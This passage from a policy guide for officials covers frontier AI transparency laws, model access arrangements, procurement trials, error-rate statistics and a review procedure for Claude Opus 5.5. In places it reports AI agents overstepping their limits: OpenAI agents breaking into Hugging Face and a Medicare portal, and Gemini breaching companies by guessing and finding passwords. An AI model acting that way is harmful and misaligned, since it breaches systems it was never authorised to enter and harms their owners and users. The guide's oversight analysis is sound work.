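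A non-specialist can check most of a published report against the statute. The table uses New York's list, which is almost word for word the same as Illinois's. Developers may put the information in a larger document, so it is usually in the system card.

| What the law requires | What to check |
|---|---|
| Basic facts: website, contact route, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use | Whether each one is there |
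| Summary of catastrophic risk assessments (large developers) | Whether it covers every danger named in the framework |
| Results of those assessments (large developers) | Whether each danger has a finding, and the threshold behind it |
| Extent of outside evaluators' involvement (large developers) | Who they were and what they tested |
| Other steps taken under the framework (large developers) | Whether the safeguards are those the framework requires at that level |
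| An explanation of any redactions | What kind of information the developer removed, and why |

The developer must publish the report by the time it releases the model. An aide should therefore save dated copies of the report and of the framework in force on the release date. If the developer later makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

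The comparison with the framework is the more valuable half of the check. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) explains that SB 53 holds companies to their own commitments. That makes it a legal question whether OpenAI's continued work on Astra broke its commitment to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It may not have, since the framework leaves room for argument about what counts as adequate. An aide doesn't have to settle that question. It is enough to send the commitment and the dates of the work to OpenAI, and to the Attorney General if OpenAI's answer is poor.

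A check like this can't show whether the tests were any good. The law requires only summaries, so a developer can comply while leaving out the conditions that produced a result. False or misleading statements are illegal unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time, and an outsider could rarely prove otherwise. The quarterly summaries on internal use and the incident reports are confidential, so the public can't tell whether a developer filed them. Holding companies to their own frameworks also favors vague frameworks, which are easier to comply with than precise ones. An official who has completed the check can write that the report addresses every item on the statutory list, but not that the model is safe or even that the developer is compliant.

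### The first year of SB 53

In November 2026, *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), reviewed the law and described its purpose as producing evidence. Companies know most about their models, so the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving the state some means of verifying their claims.

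By that standard, the first year's results were mixed. SB 53 served as a model for New York and Illinois, and it gave legal force to frameworks that companies had followed voluntarily. But Singer and colleagues conclude that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. They also treat basic matters as undecided, such as how detailed a framework has to be and how the state should sort incident reports by urgency. One of the writers has since moved to Anthropic, another to the office that receives the incident reports, and one of the advisers to OpenAI.

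SB 53's reporting duty did not cover the most prominent incident to test it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the state found that the attack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. That reading fits the definition, since nobody died or was injured. But the law was designed to produce evidence, and it did not require a report on one of the year's most informative events. The public can't yet judge how much the state learned from the incidents that did qualify, because the Office of Emergency Services won't start publishing anonymised summaries until 2027, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

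Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI asked the state to expand SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and testing. The monitoring would look for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

### What the Medicare case shows about reporting

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September.

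The organisation that the agent broke into needs prompt notice most. It can then check its logs while they still exist, close the gap the agent used, and find out whether any patients need to be told. Each of these becomes harder with time, and other intruders can use the same gap until it is closed. A regulator that receives similar reports from four companies can also compare them and see a pattern, even though each company may regard the intrusion by its own agent as a freak event.

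Even if the access happened on the last day of June and OpenAI noticed it at once, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 3 July and California's 15-day deadline on 15 July. But the American deadlines would probably not have applied at all. Unless the access led to death, injury or enormous damage, or involved the kind of deception the laws describe, it was not a critical safety incident in any of the three states. The laws also send reports to state offices, which may pass them on, and don't require the developer to tell the victim. (Other laws, on privacy or computer crime, may do so.)

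Another weakness is that the deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident, so if a company doesn't watch its agents closely, they may never begin. Legislators looking into the Medicare case should ask OpenAI when the access took place, when anyone at the company first knew, and who decided when to inform Australia. Any new reporting duty should be combined with a duty to monitor, as OpenAI itself proposes, and should require developers to notify the affected organisation.

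### How much evidence to require before acting

SB 53 grew out of a debate about what governments should do while the evidence is incomplete. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani et al., Science, July 2025) argues that evidence should guide AI policy and that policy should produce more evidence, by encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to disclose more, protecting outside researchers and monitoring harm after release. Bommasani was also a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the source of the phrase "trust but verify" and of much of the thinking behind SB 53.

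*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, warned about this way of thinking five months before the Science article, in response to earlier calls of the same kind. The paper accepts that evidence is indispensable, but argues that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study, especially when companies control the data. The tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s tried to delay regulation by demanding more evidence. The paper therefore proposes 15 regulatory goals that would help governments find and study risks.

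The two groups agree on much of the practical programme, since both want governments to compel or encourage disclosure. They differ mainly on who should bear the burden of uncertainty. The public bears it if a regulator has to demonstrate a risk before acting, while developers and their customers bear it, through delays and the loss of useful products, if a developer has to demonstrate safety before release.

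Mandatory testing before release puts more of that cost on developers. California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have required outside safety audits and a means of shutting models down. Governor Gavin Newsom agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe, but feared the bill would hold back innovation. The best argument for testing first is that some releases can't be undone. Nobody can recall open weights, and a disclosure on release day gives officials no time to respond before the release.

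Opponents reply that rules written too early may fix the wrong methods in law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The Reason Foundation praises SB 53 for "building rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". The concern about methods is serious, but the events of 2026 have weakened the Reason Foundation's point, because agents that attack outside organisations are now a demonstrated risk and SB 53 mostly doesn't cover them.

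Newsom has since moved closer to the 2024 bill. On 18 November 2026 he released recommendations from a panel of experts, described in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel recommends mandatory independent testing, a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents, and power for the state to order an emergency shutdown. It suggests state officials could assign evaluators to companies to keep the evaluators independent. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), testing would apply during training and development as well as at deployment. That would cover the stage at which the Hugging Face break-in happened.

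Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom's staff had drafted the legislation by late November and that he wants it passed before he leaves office. Legislators return on 7 December. A month is a short time to define what counts as passing a safety test, and a bill that left this to developers would require testing without setting a common standard. A provision lowering the threshold for reporting incidents would be much easier to draft, and would produce evidence that both sides of the argument say they need.

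## Access conditions and responsible use in government

Most of the duties in these laws begin when a developer releases a model, but "release" covers several arrangements. A developer can keep a model for its own staff, share it with selected partners, sell it to the public as an online service, or publish the weights for anyone to download. It can also combine these arrangements, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it released one model under two names (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and made Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, available to a small number of partners for defensive security work.

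### Who can misuse a model, watch it and withdraw it

| Form of access | Who could misuse the model | Who can monitor its use | Can anyone withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the developer only | Employees, and anyone who steals the weights | The developer | Yes, apart from stolen copies |
| Selected partners | The same people, plus the partners' staff and anyone who breaks into their accounts | The developer, and each partner for its own staff | Yes, by closing accounts |
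| General access through a service | Anyone who can open or steal an account | The developer, and an agency for its own staff if the product keeps logs | Yes, but honest customers lose it too |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable computers | Only whoever runs a particular copy | No |

The second column covers misuse by people. A model can also act beyond its instructions under any of these arrangements, including the first.

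The last row will matter most to a legislator worried about cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to detect misuse, repair safeguards and control access. The model's trained refusals remain, but anyone with the weights can often remove them easily.

Open-weight models may appeal to a manager responsible for confidential files. An agency can run one on its own computers without sending any data to the developer, and no company can change or retire it. But the agency then takes on the filtering and monitoring that a service provider would otherwise do, and a small office may have nobody to do that work.

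AISI's July 2026 study also estimates how long a new hacking ability is available only in closed models, where the developer controls access. AISI gave two open-weight Chinese models 70 short hacking tasks and some longer simulated attacks, then looked for closed models with similar results. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. On the simulated attacks it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. From these comparisons, AISI estimates a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. On tasks both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents, at advertised prices.

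The estimate applies only to hacking, and AISI warns that it doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, a later joint test by the British and American institutes found that Kimi K3, another open-weight model, did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models. Agencies can best use the gap as a rough planning figure. If a new closed model can exploit a weakness in an agency's systems today, the agency should aim to fix it within about four months.

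### What a pause on release leaves running

On 30 November 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced several delays in one essay, and some press coverage treated them as one. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that catch misuse. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring, and had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January.

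According to the headline of Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, the six-week delay was to the model's release. According to the Associated Press report published by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and the CNN report carried by Scripps News, the delay was to its training, which fits the dates. Anthropic made ending the release pause conditional on better filters and gave no date for it.

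An unreleased model still carries risk because employees use it, thieves may want it, and it can do damage during a test. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May during a test of its hacking ability. The model guessed passwords in one case and found them in a public repository in the other two. KTVU reports that Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal inquired. Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally, and to let regulators block internal use, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

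Outsiders can check little of what Anthropic says about its training delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see the new one. The essay accepts that the schedule changed, because Anthropic had already described the delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay was published. An agency that reads about a "pause" therefore can't assume that the products it uses have stopped changing.

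*Beware delaying public deployment*, from AI Futures Notes, argues that delaying a model's public release may do harm if the worst misuse will come from technologies that don't exist yet, because society's general readiness would then matter more than any particular defence. The essay also acknowledges that a large gap between the models developers have and those the public can use might give defenders an advantage. Before treating a delayed release as a safety gain, officials should find out who is using the model in the meantime and for what.

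### From a safe model to a suitable use

An agency manager can't establish whether a model is safe in general, and doesn't have to. Suppose a county office pays winter heating grants and receives 12,000 applications a year. Each should include a fuel bill, proof of income and proof of address. About one in five is missing at least one of these, and a caseworker then writes to the applicant. The manager wants a model to read the scanned papers and list what is missing.

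The manager needs to know whether this product, with these settings, can list the documents missing from a heating-grant application that contains names and incomes, if a caseworker checks every list before a letter goes out. The manager's own staff can find this out.

If any part of the sentence changes, the answer may change. A model that lists missing documents well may be bad at deciding who qualifies. A product the county is allowed to use for fuel bills may be unlawful to use for medical records. If the letters go out automatically, every mistake reaches an applicant. An unnecessary letter might delay a grant by two weeks in January, while failing to notice a missing document might lead to a payment the county later has to reclaim.

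Human review needs scrutiny too. The caseworker must have the original papers on screen, enough time to read them, and authority to overrule the tool's list. If checking a list takes as long as writing one, the tool saves no time, and busy staff will probably start approving lists unread.

Official guidance can help organise this work. NIST, the federal testing centre's parent institute, describes its *AI Risk Management Framework* as voluntary. An unofficial summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, counts 72 subcategories in it. That is far more than a county office will work through, but they fall under four functions that are easy to apply. The office "governs" by naming the person who answers for the tool, "maps" by writing the long sentence above and listing who could be hurt, "measures" by running a trial, and "manages" by setting limits, continuing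 to check the tool and deciding when to switch it off.

According to NIST's website, the agency is revising its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), and the White House has told it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those instructions don't affect the framework's four functions, but an aide who cites the framework should give the version.

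Federal agencies also have binding rules. The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It reserves its strictest duties for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, summarise what an agency must then do:

- test the system before deployment, in conditions that reflect the real world
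- write an impact assessment that covers the purpose, the expected benefit, the risks and the quality of the data
- have a reviewer elsewhere in the agency look for gaps in that assessment
- monitor the system afterwards for changes in how it works

If the heating office were a federal agency, a tool that refused grants would almost certainly fall into this category, but one that only listed missing papers might not. Most uses seem to fall outside it. Federal agencies reported 1,700 uses of AI in 2024 and labelled a little over 10% as affecting rights or safety under the categories of the time. Managers have to decide for themselves how much checking is enough for the rest. The memorandum doesn't bind states, counties or Congress, but they can still use its list.

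The UK government's *AI Playbook*, published in February 2025, instead sets out ten principles for every use of AI in government, whatever its impact. One is to have meaningful human control at the right stages. Where nobody can review each answer in time, as with a public chatbot, staff have to exercise that control by testing the tool thoroughly beforehand and checking it regularly once it is live. Another principle is to use the right tool for the job, which may not be AI. The heating office could first try an online form that won't submit until the applicant has attached all three documents.

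### A trial with 100 past cases

Ho and colleagues describe a leading American law firm whose lawyers piloted an AI assistant for more than a year, apparently without rigorous measures of whether it saved time or money. The county office can run a better test in a week because it has thousands of closed files in which staff have already worked out what was missing. Those files are also very unlikely to be in a model's training data, whereas a public benchmark may be.

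The manager first writes down what counts as an error and how many errors would end the project, because people who like a new tool tend to excuse its mistakes. Staff then draw 100 files at random from the past year. If they pick memorable files or leave out badly scanned ones, the result won't reflect the office's real work.

Before uploading anything, the office has to confirm that it is allowed to put these papers into the product. If it hasn't signed a contract yet, it can black out names and account numbers. Staff use the same product, settings and written instructions that caseworkers would have later, and record the model's version and the date. They also withhold the old answers from the model, including any letter in the file that names the missing document.

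Next, a caseworker compares the 100 lists with the old answers, and a colleague settles the disagreements. Some of the old answers will be wrong, and a model shouldn't lose a point for catching a mistake from last year. The comparison takes ten hours at about six minutes per file.

It helps to have another caseworker do the same 100 files without the model, so the office can compare the tool with its present service, which also makes mistakes. A small difference, such as two errors by the model and four by the caseworker, could easily be due to chance.

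This part of the trial tests only the model. To test the review as well, the manager can plant ten wrong lists among real ones and count how many the caseworkers correct. If they miss half, the office shouldn't rely on human review to catch the model's errors.

### What no errors in 100 means

Suppose the model gets all 100 right. As with a perfect benchmark score, the true error rate could still be about 3%. To see why, call that rate *p*. The chance of no errors in *n* cases is

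(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model that gets 3% of files wrong still has about a 4.8% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰), or roughly one in 20, of making no errors in a trial of 100 files. Statisticians usually take 5% as the limit for this chance. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the rule of three, *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For the heating office, a 3% error rate would mean 360 errors a year in 12,000 applications.

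The rule applies only when there were no errors at all. The table gives the corresponding upper limits when there were some.

| Errors found | True rate could be as high as, after 100 cases | After 300 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 6.2% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 10.2% | 3.5% |

Only about 20 of the 100 files would have a document missing, so the model would have only about 20 chances to overlook one. Even if it caught all 20, it could still be overlooking about 14% of incomplete applications, or more than 300 a year. (The rule of three gives 15% because it is less accurate for small numbers.) The office can fix this by pulling more incomplete files from the archive until it has 100 of them, and by reporting misses and false alarms separately. The same applies to any group the office is worried about, such as self-employed applicants or people who write in Spanish.

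The calculation also assumes that next year's applications will resemble last year's. If the power company redesigns its bills, the model might misread every one. A trial of 100 files will also usually miss rare but serious errors. An error that happens once in 1,000 files has less than a 10% chance of appearing in the trial. If one such error could cut off a family's heating, the caseworker's check has to stay, however good the trial results are.

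### What to put in the contract

An office can run this trial only if its contract allows it. Ho and colleagues describe a prominent law school that was about to license a new AI platform when it found a clause forbidding any "test or review" of the system. The school had experts in AI governance and a standing committee on AI. The company removed the restriction after last-minute negotiations, but only because someone had read the licence and objected. The school may have had more influence than it expected, or the clause may have been boilerplate that the company cared little about.

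A federal agency would have had stronger grounds. A second memorandum of April 2025, M-25-22, requires agencies to ensure that their contracts let them meet their testing duties. It also calls for quality-assurance surveillance plans, under which government staff check a contractor's results against measurable targets. A county has to write these terms into its contracts itself. The right to test should let it use its own cases, hire an outside tester, repeat the test after any update, and share the results with other public bodies. If it cannot share them, every county in the state may have to discover the same fault separately.

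The terms on data should state where the supplier stores the office's papers, how long it keeps them, who can read them, and whether it may train models on them. M-25-22 directs federal agencies to prohibit training on their non-public data without their explicit consent. Confidentiality conflicts with monitoring for misuse, which requires the developer to look at what customers send. If a caseworker's upload triggers an alert, an employee of the developer might read an applicant's bank statement. The office should find out how often this happens and how long the developer keeps flagged material, and should keep its most sensitive papers off the service if either is unacceptable.

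Offices need notice of version changes because a trial result for one version may not hold for the next. A good clause gives 30 days' warning and keeps the old version available during that time, so staff can run the 100 files on both. It should also cover changes to filters and to how requests are routed. Since Fable 5's return in July 2026, for example, Anthropic has sent any request that the filters block to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic notifies the user, but an office that logs only the answers won't know later which model wrote them.

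Exit terms should let the office leave with its documents, instructions and logs in a format that another product can read. They should also require the supplier to delete its copies, and to stop charging if it suspends the service for any reason.

A small county may get none of this from a large developer with standard terms. It can buy jointly with other counties, or through a reseller that has already negotiated better terms. If it still can't get the right to test, it should limit the product to work where mistakes do little harm and staff notice them right away.

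### When a supplier's model disappears

At 5:21 pm Eastern on 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. The order was part of the same contested federal oversight of releases that delayed GPT-5.6. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. Willison had a program send Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute. The program received a reply at 6:57 pm Pacific and an error message at 6:59, a little over four and a half hours after the order.

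Active sessions ended with an error, and requests from other companies' software stopped working, according to Arvutimaailm's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*. The customers had done nothing wrong, and an ordinary contract would not have kept the models running.

Accounts differ on how long the suspension lasted. The 18 days in Happy Mag's *Anthropic's most powerful AI is back after an 18-day shutdown* match the time until the government lifted the controls on 30 June, while De Mooy's 19 days match the time until access returned on 1 July. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* calls it a "roughly three-week freeze". The length also varied by customer. Some US organisations could use Mythos 5 again after the government approved them on 26 June, while customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon,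 Google or Microsoft had to wait for those services to reconnect it after 1 July.

In 19 days the heating office would receive about 625 applications, and more in winter. Its staff would need about 104 hours to check them by hand, at ten minutes each. That is manageable if staff still know how to do the checks and still have the old checklist. An office that had cut jobs because of the tool would have a backlog of grant applications in winter.

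The easiest fallback in June was another model from the same company, because the order did not cover Anthropic's other models. That would not help if a dispute, a bankruptcy or a security breach affected the whole company. An office that can't go 19 days without the tool should also run its 100 files on a second developer's product and keep an account with that developer. Buying the same model through a second cloud service is not an adequate backup, since the model can become unavailable on both at once. An open-weight model on the office's own machines is the only option that nobody else can withdraw, though it may be less accurate and somebody has to maintain it.

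Governments outside the United States have a further reason for concern, because the order was aimed at foreigners. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI and online safety, noted that the suspension had affected customers in both countries and raised the issue of technological sovereignty. American agencies may have a related problem with staff and contractors who are foreign nationals. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. An agency that already had a list of its foreign users could have responded much faster to such an order, or to a supplier's question about it.

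### When to reopen an approval

Fable 5 came back with a new filter. Anthropic reports that the filter blocks the technique that prompted the order more than 99% of the time, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, from The Decoder, mentions the same drawback. An agency that had approved Fable 5 for maintaining its software on 10 June therefore had a somewhat different product under the same name on 1 July.

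Managers can more easily spot changes that affect an approval if it is a single page listing the product, version, task, data, review arrangements and trial result. If any entry is no longer accurate, they have reason to review the approval.

| Event | What the office should do |
|---|---|
| The developer replaces the model behind the product | Run the 100 files again before switching |
| The developer changes a filter, or sends some requests to another model | Rerun the files most likely to be affected, and check which model answered |
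| The product gains access to email, shared folders or the web | Treat it as a new product, because a mistake or a hidden instruction can now do more damage |
| Staff start using it for another task or another group of applicants | Stop that use until there has been a trial for it |
| Caseworkers no longer check every list | Restore the checks, or decide openly whether the tool is good enough without them |
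| An outside evaluator or the developer reports serious misconduct by the model | Find out whether it could happen with the office's settings, and switch off any agent functions until then |
| The supplier changes owner, data terms or place of storage | Repeat the legal check |
| The government suspends the model, or changes the rules for its use | Go over to the fallback, and rerun the trial before coming back |

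Some changes come without announcement, so the office also needs a routine check. A caseworker could recheck 20 randomly chosen lists each month. The office would investigate further after one error and suspend the tool after two or more. If the true error rate is 1%, the office would suspend a good tool by mistake in fewer than 2% of months. If the rate has risen to 10%, it would find at least one error in 88% of months and two or more in 61%. The office would be slow to notice a rise from 1% to 3%, and would have to check more lists to detect a rise that small sooner.

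The approval should also have an expiry date, perhaps a year away, in case nobody notices any of these events. News about a model the office doesn't use, such as a rival's launch or a record score, is not a reason to reopen the approval.

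## A review procedure for officials, applied to Claude Opus 5.5

When a major model comes out, an official may have to comment on it within a day and make a decision about it within weeks. The procedure below spreads the review over a month. It is this reference's own synthesis, and nobody has tested whether it helps officials make better decisions.

### First day, first week, first month

On the first day, one official spends about two hours writing a one-page record. It lists the developer's main claims in full sentences, each with the older or rival model used for comparison. It also states who can use the model, through which products, and which documents the developer has published. The official saves a dated copy of each document. If none of the office's decisions depend on the release, the review ends there.

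In the first week, the office picks the three or four claims its decision depends on. It matches each claim to a test, checks whether the test supports the claim, and looks for evidence from outside the company. It then sends its remaining questions to the developer or supplier with a deadline for the reply. These questions should go out early because waiting for answers usually takes longer than any other step.

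By the end of the first month, the office decides, writes down its reasons and sets a review date. An agency can adopt the model, adopt it with limits, wait or refuse. A legislative office can do nothing, write a letter, ask for a hearing or start drafting a bill. If a vote or a contract deadline comes sooner, the office decides using the evidence it has and records which questions were still unanswered.

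| Stage | Question | What a good answer contains | What a poor answer should trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Which of our decisions depends on this model? | A named decision and its date | File the announcement and stop |
| Day | What does the developer claim, and compared with what? | Full sentences, each with a named baseline | Leave the claim out of any memo until someone finds the baseline |
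| Day | Who can use the model, and for what? | Products, restricted uses, and any older model that takes over blocked requests | Ask the supplier in writing which model will answer our requests |
| Day | What has the developer published? | System card, the framework in force, a risk report | Ask where the missing item is, and check whether the law requires it |
| Week | Which test supports each claim? | A named test that resembles the claimed use | Narrow the claim to what the test measured |
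| Week | Did the old and new models take the test under the same conditions? | Harness, effort, attempts and number of tasks for both | Treat the improvement as unproven |
| Week | Which danger findings have changed since the last model, and why? | The definition of each level, the evidence on both sides, and a reason for any new wording | Send that finding to a technical adviser |
| Week | What can a user still do with the safeguards on? | Results for the product as customers get it | Keep the model away from email, the web and other outside material |
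| Week | Who outside the company checked this, and what did they leave out? | Payment, access, time, editing rights and scope | Record the finding as the developer's own |
| Month | Does it work on our own cases? | Error counts from a trial, against a limit set beforehand | Keep the present tool or method |
| Month | Who would notice a mistake here, and who can switch the model off? | Two named people and a fallback | Allow no use in which a mistake reaches the public unseen |
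| Month | What would change our minds, and when do we look again? | A short list of events and a date | Withhold approval until there is one |

A legislative office with no cases of its own can ask whether the agencies it oversees have run a trial, and read the results.

### Borrowing expertise and checking the adviser

A generalist can do all of the first day's work alone. They can also find out who paid an outside tester, organise a trial with closed files, and write the record. Expert help is worth finding for three jobs: judging whether a biology or hacking test resembles the real danger it is meant to represent, working out whether a difference between two scores is due to more than chance when the conditions are complicated, and looking for flaws in a developer's argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

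Officials can first look for expertise inside the government. A city's security officer can read a finding about cyberattacks, and a statistician in the health department can check a margin of error in an afternoon. Congressional offices can consult the Government Accountability Office's technologists, and state offices may be able to consult a nearby public university. Another agency that already uses the product may know more about its faults than any of these experts.

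Some specialist methods are also free to read. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* links to guides on what can be learned about a developer's models from its internal incidents, whether the developer's own agents could do serious harm without anyone noticing, and how much AI is speeding up the company's research. An aide can't carry out these analyses but can ask an adviser whether the developer has done something comparable. The same page lists METR's reviews of developers' risk assessments.

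A narrow question gets a more useful answer than a request for general views, such as "Is this model dangerous?" For example, an adviser can answer "Does the evidence on these four pages support the finding that the model can't help design a new weapon, and what is missing?" in one page. The adviser should also state how sure they are and what would change their mind.

Before sending any material, the office should ask the adviser a few things in writing:

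- Which AI developers, investors or campaign groups have paid you or your employer in the past three years?
- Do you own shares or options in a developer, or are you discussing a job with one?
- Does your research depend on free access to a developer's models?
- Have you signed a confidentiality agreement that limits what you can tell us?
- Have you taken a public position on this company or on a bill about it?

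A "yes" doesn't disqualify an adviser, since most people who understand these models have worked with the companies that make them. The office should record the answer alongside the advice. If much depends on the advice, the office can put the same question to a second person with different ties. If the two disagree about a fact, the office knows to ask the developer about it.

### The written record

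The record should start with a one-page summary, followed by the evidence. The summary gives the decision, who made it, each claim the decision relied on, and whether the evidence for that claim came from the developer, an outsider or the office's own trial. It also lists the unanswered questions, the advisers and their interests, and the review date. Anyone in the office who disagreed with the decision can add two lines.

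Staff change jobs, and a successor who reads "the model is reliable" can't tell whether the office found this itself or copied it from a press release. Phrases such as "Anthropic reports" and "we found in 100 files" identify the source. Open-records laws may also let the public read the page, so a supplier's confidential material should go in a separate file.

Some researchers want developers to supply a short document of this kind. Brooks, Huang and Mace, in *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, a 2024 brief for the Aspen Strategy Group, proposed "policy model cards" in plain language, with six parts:

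- the purpose of the model
- where its data came from
- its performance before and after deployment
- its known limitations, risks and biases
- its effects on society
- comparable models from other countries

Congress or the White House would tell NIST to write a template, and federal agencies would adapt it to their own work. Companies would take part voluntarily, in return for recognition on NIST's website. An agency could also require a card before signing a contract, which would probably motivate suppliers more than recognition would.

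Rewriting technical documents in plain language can remove details that officials need. Brooks and colleagues rewrite part of Meta's technical card for its Llama 3.1 model for lay readers, but their version omits the size of the training data, about 15 trillion pieces of text. An aide would need that figure to estimate whether the model crosses a legal computing threshold. The six parts also leave out who ran the tests, which safeguards were on and who has access. A developer is also a poor source on how its model compares with foreign rivals or how it will affect society.

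The brief's case study shows how much a model card's contents depend on the person who fills it in. A 2023 study found child sexual abuse material in a public collection of 400 million images used to train many models. The card for one of those models, which users downloaded more than a million times in September 2024, warned of "disturbing content" but did not mention the study. It also omitted that the filter offered as a remedy had correctly tagged only four of twelve harmful items in a sample.

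There is some evidence that a short card helps readers. For *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues designed a card with help from 12 people in focus groups and tested it on 235 others in the United States. The card describes one use of an AI system, giving its purpose, its risk level under the EU's AI Act, its benefits, its data, and each risk beside the measure meant to reduce it. Each participant read the card for one invented system and a full report for another, in random order. One system let supermarket customers pay by face recognition, and the other read number plates in a car park. After reading each document, participants wrote an email for or against the system. Two of the researchers graded the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

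| Group | Participants | Average grade with report | Average grade with card | Average time with report | Average time with card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 65 | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 65 | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 58% |
| General public | 105 | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 70% |

The compliance experts are the participants most like officials, and they wrote clearly better emails in about three-quarters of the time. Participants' knowledge of AI made no significant difference.

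But the better emails don't show that the card improved decisions, because participants were free to support or oppose either system and neither choice counted as wrong. The graders had helped write the card, and they gave marks for mentioning risks and the measures against them, which the card prints side by side. Some participants found the card too simple for a complex decision. The researchers also wrote both documents and had no product to sell, whereas a developer that fills in its own card chooses which risks to list.

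The study therefore supports putting a short page on top and attaching the full documents. The office should write that page itself. Bogucka and colleagues cite research that people who are uncomfortable with numbers understand "3 out of 10" better than "30%".

### Opus 5.5 on the first day

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Suppose the county heating office uses the previous model, Opus 5, to list the documents missing from grant applications, and has to decide whether to switch.

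Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) makes four main claims. The model performs at the level of Claude Fable 5.1, then Anthropic's most advanced public model, "on most work"; costs 40% less to run than Opus 5; is "the new leading model"; and has the best results so far on the company's automated test of behaviour. The first two claims have different baselines, but Digital Trends' *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1 level performance* merges them. It reports this performance "at a 40% lower price", which a reader would take to mean lower than Fable's. Journal du Net's *Anthropic dégaine Opus 5.5* correctly reports that the model is about 40% cheaper to run than Opus 5 and 60% cheaper than Fable 5.1.

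Anyone can use the model through Anthropic or through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that most cybersecurity tasks go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Organisations doing biological research can apply for broader access if the safeguards interfere with their work, and Anthropic plans to give verified security professionals broader access too. According to Digital Trends, some biology requests go to Opus 5.

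The announcement, the system card, and a summary of METR's outside evaluation all have the same date. The card refers to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a second framework, and a risk report from August. The aide saves all of these documents, which make a fairly complete set.

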